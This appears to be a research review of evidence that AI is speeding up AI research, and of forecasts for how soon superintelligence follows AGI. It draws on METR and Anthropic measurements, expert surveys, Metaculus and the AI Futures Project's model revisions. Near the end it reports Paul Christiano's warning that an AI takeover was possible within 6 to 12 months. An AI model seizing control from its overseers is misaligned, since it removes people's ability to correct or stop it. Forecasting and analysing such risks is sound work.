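METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Researchers randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. The speedup on this task compared with working without AI could be much larger, since both groups used AI. But the study covers only one task, whose result can be measured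 by timing the program, and it doesn't measure how much AI helps researchers decide what to work on.

### Did extra chips do part of the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that computing power for experiments may still explain a large part of it. A company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have more ideas to test.

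Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by the same factor as the company multiplies research compute, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's estimate of 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to compute.

In this formula, research labour would have to rise 5.3-fold for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast with the same chips. If research compute rose by the same factor as labour, a 2.5-fold increase in both would be enough.

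The argument's weakness is that it infers Anthropic's actions from its incentives. The company could get more chips for research only by buying them or taking them from training and customers, and it may have been unable to move so many within a year. The extra chips may also have been useful only because AI gave researchers more to test, in which case AI may deserve credit for their contribution. But that would not strengthen the case for a very short interval between AGI and superintelligence, because if chips provided a third of the acceleration, that part would not continue once the supply stopped growing.

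### What the companies count

Anthropic has also published a measure of how much of its research AI does, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. Over 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous.

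To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from a month of work records, messages and documents. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Errors in Claude's judgement of its own work could therefore bias the result. The measure is also weak evidence of speed, since AI-led research might take as long as before if people still have to wait for experiments.

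The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is hard to extrapolate. The share would reach 51% in February 2027 if it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but 92% if it followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd as expecting Claude to lead research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

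In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday, according to *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?* (Tunguz, 2026). If an agent-workday is also eight hours, that is about 25 hours, roughly what one agent would log by running day and night. Tunguz, a venture investor, suggests that much of the apparent threefold gain may come from these longer hours. The figure measures activity and does not show whether the agents' work was worth as much as a researcher's. Naam's comparison of tokens with experiments at OpenAI is another reason for caution.

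According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

DeepMind's researchers could still be much more productive than before. Doubling their productivity would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3, which would be hard to see in a noisy index. DeepMind may also use AI less effectively than Anthropic does, or its index may measure different skills.

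In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. He did not estimate the size of the effect. His remark and the October report could both be right if AI's help mostly made up for research getting harder, or if the effect became noticeable only in the latest models. Either way, Anthropic's doubling has not yet been shown across the industry.

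In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, rather than company data, to examine whether language models had sped up discovery. Algorithms is the field closest to AI research. Counts of security flaws are harder to interpret, since they can rise just because more people and agents are looking. None of these records would show a speed-up in the development of methods that AI companies keep secret.

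### A step, a steady faster rate or compounding?

A doubling of the pace over one year could mean three things for 2027. Anthropic may have made a single large jump and returned to its old rate, or moved to a faster rate that will stay constant, or its progress may be speeding up with each new model.

The evidence for a single jump comes from the public models, whose scores leap with Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise fit the old rate quite well. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models in METR's data instead continue the faster rise. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four measures of capability, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

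A jump followed by a faster rate also fits the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a line 1.63 times as steep afterwards. The chart has too few models to easily distinguish this version from METR's.

We can compare the predictions using the recent trend of 29 AECI points a year that dprkay cites. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. For compounding in the table, we assume that the rate starts 2027 at 29 points a year and doubles smoothly by December.

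| Reading | Points gained by end of March 2027 | By end of June | By end of December |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time step, then the old rate | 3.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Step, then 1.63 times the old rate | 6.2 | 12.4 | 24.9 |
| Steady rate at 1.9 times the old one | 7.3 | 14.5 | 29.0 |
| Compounding | 7.9 | 17.3 | 41.8 |

A return to the old rate should be visible by the summer. Telling a steady rate from a compounding one will take longer, because at the end of March the two differ by less than 1 point, which is smaller than the 1.6 to 1.7 points between two versions of what dprkay takes to be the same model. By December the two rates would differ by about 13 points, if the tests still work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic expects its figures to change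 if companies agree to slow down.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent rate of improvement in research taste and got a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027, even assuming no further acceleration. They shortened their forecasts after METR's report. Cotra writes that if progress is compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

In favour of compounding, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis. Estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 and then 1.9. Compounding would produce such a rise, but all three figures lie within the confidence interval of METR's estimate.

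The staff's reports give less support to self-sustaining acceleration. The productivity uplift they claimed tripled, from a factor of about 4 in the spring to about 12 in November. AECI would have risen by about 15 points in that time, so claimed productivity rose by about 8% per point, well below the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration. This comparison assumes that AECI uses the same scale as Epoch's index. If staff exaggerated more in the spring than in the autumn, the real gain per point was larger.

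Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links and asks what the report shows about each:

- More capable AI adds research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in labour.
- More labour adds to total research effort, even without more chips. Progress has already doubled without hitting a limit, which rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage of chips could still slow research later.
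- More research effort makes AI more capable. The evidence here is only slightly stronger than before.

If Tadepalli is right about research compute, the evidence on the second link is weaker than Davidson suggests, because Anthropic's researchers had more chips as well as more help from AI. Davidson concludes that full automation is closer than expected but that an intelligence explosion afterwards "could go either way". Even without an intelligence explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. At that pace, the six years of progress that Patel expects in one year would take two to three years.

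## What surveys and forecasting panels say about the interval

Most scenario writers and investors in recursive self-improvement wrote about superintelligence because they already expected it. Surveys and forecasting panels can also reach people who are less interested in the subject. Few surveys or panels have asked directly about the time from AGI to superintelligence, and the typical answers range from about two years to well over a decade.

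### The expert surveys

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013, which they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI able to do the work of "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents had to assume that such AI would exist one day, then estimate the chance that 2 years and 30 years after it arrived there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions".

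Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups to take a survey, and 170 replied. The median answers were a 10% chance of superintelligence within 2 years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years.

| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
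| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

People from the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies and were much more confident than everyone else, so they raised the overall figure of 75% considerably. The most-cited researchers put the chance of superintelligence arriving within 30 years at only 50%.

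The research group AI Impacts put a similar question to machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals, though each person answered only some of the questions. The starting point was more demanding than in the earlier survey, because machines had to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

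In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions 2 years after that point. The median chance for 30 years after was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the two later rounds.

Neither survey asked when the chance of superintelligence would reach 50%, but we can estimate this from the answers for year 2 and year 30. For Müller and Bostrom's respondents as a whole, the estimate is 11 to 19 years after human-level AI, depending on how the probability is spread between those two years. For the 2023 respondents, it is 17 to 24 years.

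Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. In the version they described, AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of the respondents gave the argument at least about an even chance. This can be consistent with the 10% chance respondents gave to vastly better AI within two years, because the argument allows up to five years and concerns the speed of technological progress rather than how capable AI becomes.

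Answers to another question suggest why many of them expected a slow transition. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. They thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less work by researchers or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the scenario writers expect. But so many respondents answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

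The 2023 AI Impacts survey seems to be the latest edition. As of January 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a guide to the survey's methods, but no new survey. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

### Metaculus: a median of 28 months

In December 2021, casens (2021) asked members of the online forecasting platform Metaculus, in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, how long after a "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI would appear. Members can revise their forecasts at any time. By autumn 2026, 357 people had answered, and the median was 28.1 months. The middle half of the distribution ran from 8.45 to 117 months, or almost ten years.

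Interpolating between these values gives roughly a 45% chance of superintelligence within two years, compared with 10% in the expert surveys. It also gives about 30% within one year and a little over 50% within three. Lifland's December 2025 forecast is similar for one and three years, at 30% and 60%, but it counts from the Automated Coder milestone.

A weak AGI on Metaculus is a single system that passes a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. This is far less than matching capable people at nearly all cognitive work. The forecasts for other milestones show how much the starting point matters:

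- The median date for weak AGI was September 3, 2027. Adding 28.1 months gives superintelligence in early January 2030.
- The median date for the first "general AI", a harder milestone, was November 8, 2030, ten months after that.

These dates imply that superintelligence comes before general AI. Medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent with each other, and about 1,900 people answered the question about general AI. That milestone also includes a robotics test, which a superintelligence limited to cognitive work might fail. Still, we can't use the 28 months as a forecast of the time from AGI, as defined here, to superintelligence.

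The median on casens's question was longer in November 2024, at 42.2 months. It fell to 29.9 months in July 2025, rose to 32.6 in October 2025 and has changed little since. Either forecasters think the events of 2026 are better evidence of when AGI will arrive than of what happens afterwards, or many of them have not updated their forecasts. Only 25 more people answered between October 2025 and autumn 2026.

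Forecasters also have little to gain from careful work on this question, because nobody can score their forecasts until both milestones have passed. Metaculus has scheduled the question to resolve in 2200. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 12% chance that superintelligence would take more than 50 years.

Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) concerns a similar interval, but for a "superintelligent oracle", an AI that answers questions. The median forecast in October 2025 was 22.4 months, ten months shorter than for superintelligent AI. A shorter interval makes sense if answering questions is easier than doing everything well.

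### Would AI research become three times faster?

Other panels have considered the speed-up that a short interval would require. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

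The forecasters predicted growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power and algorithms. Its growth between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. The question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

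If effective compute had grown 10-fold a year during those six years, it would have grown a million-fold in total. To match that in two years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year. Patel expects six years' worth of progress in one year, twice the pace in METR's question.

The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The participants then answered again, assuming particular test results.

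| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical |

Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat people at day-long research tasks, partly because many already expected that by 2027. When both groups assumed that AI beat people at month-long projects, their forecasts were much closer, but almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs; the experts' median hardly moved. The experts considered the acceleration more likely than not only if there was agreement that AI could replace researchers.

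Both groups thought that a large acceleration in chip supply was unlikely and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up. They therefore expected any acceleration to come from software, as the scenario writers do.

There were only 18 participants, so replacing one or two of them could have changed these medians noticeably, and METR treats the results as only suggestive. The results also predate METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The same people would probably give higher odds now, although one company progressing at double speed for a year is still far from the whole frontier progressing at triple speed for two years.

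In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a workshop on the same subject. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that the experts there also disagreed about how likely automated research was to cause rapid acceleration.

### A large panel without an interval

The Forecasting Research Institute's main panel is much larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. The published results give dates for AGI but not the time from AGI to superintelligence.

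Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists. The AGI had to be available to buy, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050, while superforecasters gave a date of 2047.

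An earlier round, in November and December 2025, was meant to examine whether AI-driven research could cause an explosion of capabilities. But the questions described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were about a programming benchmark, company valuations, junior hiring and the size of data centres. All of these could change for reasons unrelated to self-improvement. A company might hire fewer junior programmers because AI writes code well, even if its research is no faster.

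### What researchers said in interviews

Interviews can show why people disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine came from universities, and five came from industry or non-profit organisations.

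The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They then asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?" They also asked how AI 2027 compared with each person's own expectations. They did not ask for a number of months or years, so the study gives no median interval.

Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but participants in 16 interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Seventeen people described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research, but they disagreed about what happens after that.

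Their reasons match the bottlenecks that modellers study. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be the harder part for AI. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but recognising the good ones would be hard. A forecasting researcher distinguished choosing experiments from implementing them, which is also the distinction between SAR and AC.

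Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues offer several explanations. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail and could discuss the subject openly at work. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said raising such ideas could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have reason to impress investors.

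Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release AI that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Private use could distort measurements of the interval, because the Forecasting Research Institute counts AGI only once it is on sale, and Metaculus counts it only once it is publicly announced. If a company used an AGI privately for a year and then announced it, the interval would look a year shorter to the public than it was.

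The study is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and others came from searches for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion". A single author developed the categories, and an AI model sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

### Why the answers diverge

Small changes in wording can change forecasts a great deal. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the chance of human-level AI by certain years, and the other half for the year in which the chance would reach certain levels. For the same milestone, the first group's median was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. Both expert surveys asked about the interval in the first way, naming 2 and 30 years, so their estimates of it may be too long. Metaculus instead lets its members draw a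 whole probability distribution.

People's answers to the parts of a question may also conflict with their answer to the whole. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, feeds forecasts from a 2022 tournament into a model based on computing power. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. The model may be wrong, but someone who accepts its assumptions and rejects its result should be able to explain why.

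Researchers can also misdescribe the question they asked. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The panellists had actually forecast what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected its wording, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

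The share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. For example, a forecaster might give rapid progress a 10% chance and expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 15% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%, more than double the forecaster's 10% probability.

The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, participants in the AGI conferences were far more confident than the most-cited researchers, and some sceptics did not answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three responded. They found no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later, but three answers are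 too few to settle this, and the check did not cover the interval.

Volunteers for surveys on AI forecasting lean the other way, toward earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one such survey as tracking something like the worldview of AI 2027. Its respondents' median date was 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for a milestone that is easier in most respects, and they answered more than a year later. Both differences should have narrowed the gap, so much of the 20-year difference probably comes from who took part.

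Most of the evidence also predates the events of 2026. In 2023, researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. They underestimated the speed of progress towards human-level AI and could still be right about the interval. However, they had never seen an AI company report that AI was doing a large share of its research. The interviews and METR's pilot date from the summer of 2025, and the expert panel's latest AGI forecasts came five months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

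Sarma and colleagues find wider problems with AGI forecasting. The field has no resolved AGI forecasts with which to check anyone's accuracy, its benchmarks often stop being informative within two years, and nobody independent routinely tests the most influential models. They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. They recommend more conditional forecasts, which state what people would expect if a particular event happened. METR's pilot collected such forecasts for AI research, but no large panel has yet made them for the interval.

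### The intervals side by side

| Source | Date of forecast | Start point | End point | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scenarios** | | | | |
| AI 2027, as summarized by Astral Codex Ten | April 2025 | AI passes the human level | Superintelligence | Well under a year |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Automated AI research | Superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI matches the best experts in every field | About 1 year |
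| **Investors and executives** | | | | |
| Schmidt | April 2025 | Human-level AI | AI smarter than all humans combined | 1–3 years (implied) |
| Son | June 2024 | AI 1 to 10 times as smart as a person | AI 10,000 times as smart as humans | 5 years |
| **Models and modellers' forecasts** | | | | |
| Davidson | 2023 | AI can do all cognitive tasks | Superintelligence | Probably under 1 year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | 13 months (median) |
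| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Median between 1 and 3 years |
| **Surveys and platforms** | | | | |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI can do most professions as well as a typical person | AI far better than everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | AI vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
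| Metaculus | Autumn 2026 | Weak AGI | First superintelligent AI | 28 months (median) |

The two expert surveys are the easiest to compare because they used the same two periods and similar end points. The 2023 respondents started from a higher level of AI, which should have shortened their interval, yet they gave a lower chance of reaching the end point within 30 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast can also be compared with Lifland's later one, since both start with automated coding. Aschenbrenner and Patel start from nearly the same level of AI, but Patel's forecast ends with AI that equals the best experts, so Aschenbrenner predicts more progress within the year.

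Davidson's result conflicts with the 2023 survey. Both start from AI that can do everything people can, although only the survey includes physical work. Davidson thought superintelligence would probably follow within a year, while the median researcher gave a 10% chance of vastly better AI within two years. Different definitions are unlikely to explain a disagreement this large.

The Metaculus forecast also conflicts with the surveys. Its interval should be longer than theirs because it starts from a much easier milestone, but its median is far shorter. Schmidt's and Son's rows do not match any of the others because nobody else in the table uses their end points.

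## How the forecasts have been revised and scored

Members of the AI Futures Project published four revisions to their forecasts between December 2025 and November 2026 and explained each one. The first revision moved their milestones later, and the next three moved them earlier. These revisions show how forecasters respond to new evidence better than surveys do. Surveys show little about this because they rarely question the same people twice.

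The table gives median dates for the Automated Coder (AC), using figures from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August update by Lifland and colleagues. The first row is instead for the slightly more demanding superhuman coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | – |
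| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model in which AI helps research less before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in the length of coding task AI can complete |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods, based on coding productivity and revenue |

The ranges around these medians are wide. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. In November the group forecast that the next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), would probably arrive during 2027, with a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

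### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's date for the superhuman coder. One version of that model extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. It gave roughly 40% weight to a curve on which the first doubling of that length took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

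On that curve, the first ten doublings take 29 months, the next ten take 10 months, and all the rest together take less than 6. The total is 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the task length becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. One reader reran the simulation with a starting length of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

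titotal also objected that the model treated the 10% as certain, although the result depended heavily on it, and that the arguments for this particular curve were weak. A recent speed-up in METR's data, for example, is compatible with many different curves.

Lifland read the critique for factual errors before it came out, dropped one of the arguments and added uncertainty about the 10%. The team replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility and challenged critics to build a better model. It first said the critique would not move its overall median much, then added that the resulting changes might.

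The critique examined the forecast of when AI would automate coding but did not test the forecast of what would follow. The group still prefers a curve that rises to infinity because it expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length.

### Why the December model gave later dates

With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

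| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly for the growth in task length | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Computing power for experiments counted as an input | 1 year |

The two-year item corrects several faults. The old model ignored that research gets harder, so AI that doubled researchers' output would have permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency. It also overestimated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated, partly because of a bug. If the old model used a plain exponential curve for task length, the difference was 3.25 years instead of five.

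Most of this shift came from fixing the model rather than from new evidence about AI. Lifland's own forecast moved by only about two years because he had never fully trusted the old model. His median was 2030 when the old model's output was December 2028.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model simulates many possible futures, each with different values for uncertain inputs such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each simulated future passes through three stages.

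1. **Automating coding.** In its original form, the model extrapolates METR's task lengths to a level that the forecaster thinks corresponds to AC. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, and for AI's own help with research.
2. **Automating research taste.** This stage ends with SAR. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI already is at choosing experiments, and how quickly it gets better.
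3. **Self-improvement without people.** AI does all the research, and the simulation runs until progress approaches an assumed upper limit on intelligence.

Only some of the inputs come from data, and the forecasters guess the rest.

The group judges how explosive the third stage would be by asking whether better research taste alone could make AI's speed-up of research double faster each time. This depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than median researchers do, how fast AI's taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

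In AI 2027's model, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before, but in the new model's median case, each takes 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling took 3 months, five doublings would take about 8 months at the old ratio and 22 months at the new one. The simulated takeoffs are faster than the 22-month figure implies because the company also keeps buying chips. The doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in AI 2027's model.

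### Two moves earlier in 2026

By April, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. METR had published a new version of its measurements, and new models continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of 4 months, that alone moves his AC forecast about six months earlier, roughly a third of his total change.

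The group had long been unhappy with task length as a guide, because nobody knows what length corresponds to full coding automation. In August, Lifland and colleagues introduced two alternatives. The first extrapolates AI companies' revenue as their models improve. The second, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times more productive AI makes software engineers.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, so the gain was 1, and that the gain doubled every 5 months. He put the uplift at AC at 20, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

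| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR experiment | May 2029 |

METR thought its experiment understated the true uplift, while the staff probably overstated it. Even so, the four dates span less than two years.

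Kokotajlo was encouraged that methods based on task length, revenue and uplift gave similar dates for AC. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit their existing views may have influenced those choices.

### November: filtering the simulated futures

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI, implied an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the group's model had given under a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November.

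Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its inputs but discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's finding. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR is February 2027, and AI typically already has the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026 gives later dates, because it favours futures in which the acceleration grows more slowly.

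The group set this result beside several simpler methods.

| Method | Main assumption | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate, without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation chart | The shares of work at each level of automation keep following their recent trends | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of capability | Each point on the capability index multiplies research productivity by more than the last | July or December 2027 |
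| Staff reports of uplift | The reports are accurate, and uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | The model is sound, and AI has sped up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is less reassuring because several of the methods use data from Anthropic. If those figures exaggerate AI's contribution, the dates based on them are all too early.

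The filter is also risky when a model has given such a low probability to what happened. Suppose a model produces 1,000 futures. In 40 of them, AI has already greatly accelerated progress, and 30 of those 40 reach SAR in 2027. Of the other 960, 192 reach SAR that year. If the measured acceleration is certainly right, only the 40 matter, and the chance of SAR in 2027 is 75%.

If a report like METR's would appear in 60% of fast futures and, because of measurement errors or extra chips, in 5% of slower ones, the 40 fast futures count as 24 and the other 960 count as 48. The chance of SAR in 2027 then drops to 38%. The slower futures matter this much because they started with a much higher probability in the model.

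Tadepalli doubts the reports of very large speed-ups from AI. By his calculation, if AI made each Anthropic researcher 7 times faster, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli calculates a speed-up of only about 1.3 times from this answer, though the speed-up over working without AI would be larger.

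Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks much of the November updating was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

### Christiano's change of view

The METR report also prompted new predictions from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, a standard argument for a gradual takeoff, predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past economic growth.

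In November 2026, Christiano told Patel in an interview that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

This change deserves more weight than another warning from someone who always expected an explosion. But it does not independently confirm the AI Futures Project's forecast, since both were reacting to the same report. The two predictions are also about different things. AI could become far more capable in 2027, but if companies took years to put it to use, the economy might still double over four years before it doubled in one.

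### Did the interval change, or only its start?

Most of these revisions concern when the self-improvement loop starts. The forecast time from automated coding to superintelligence changed much less, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

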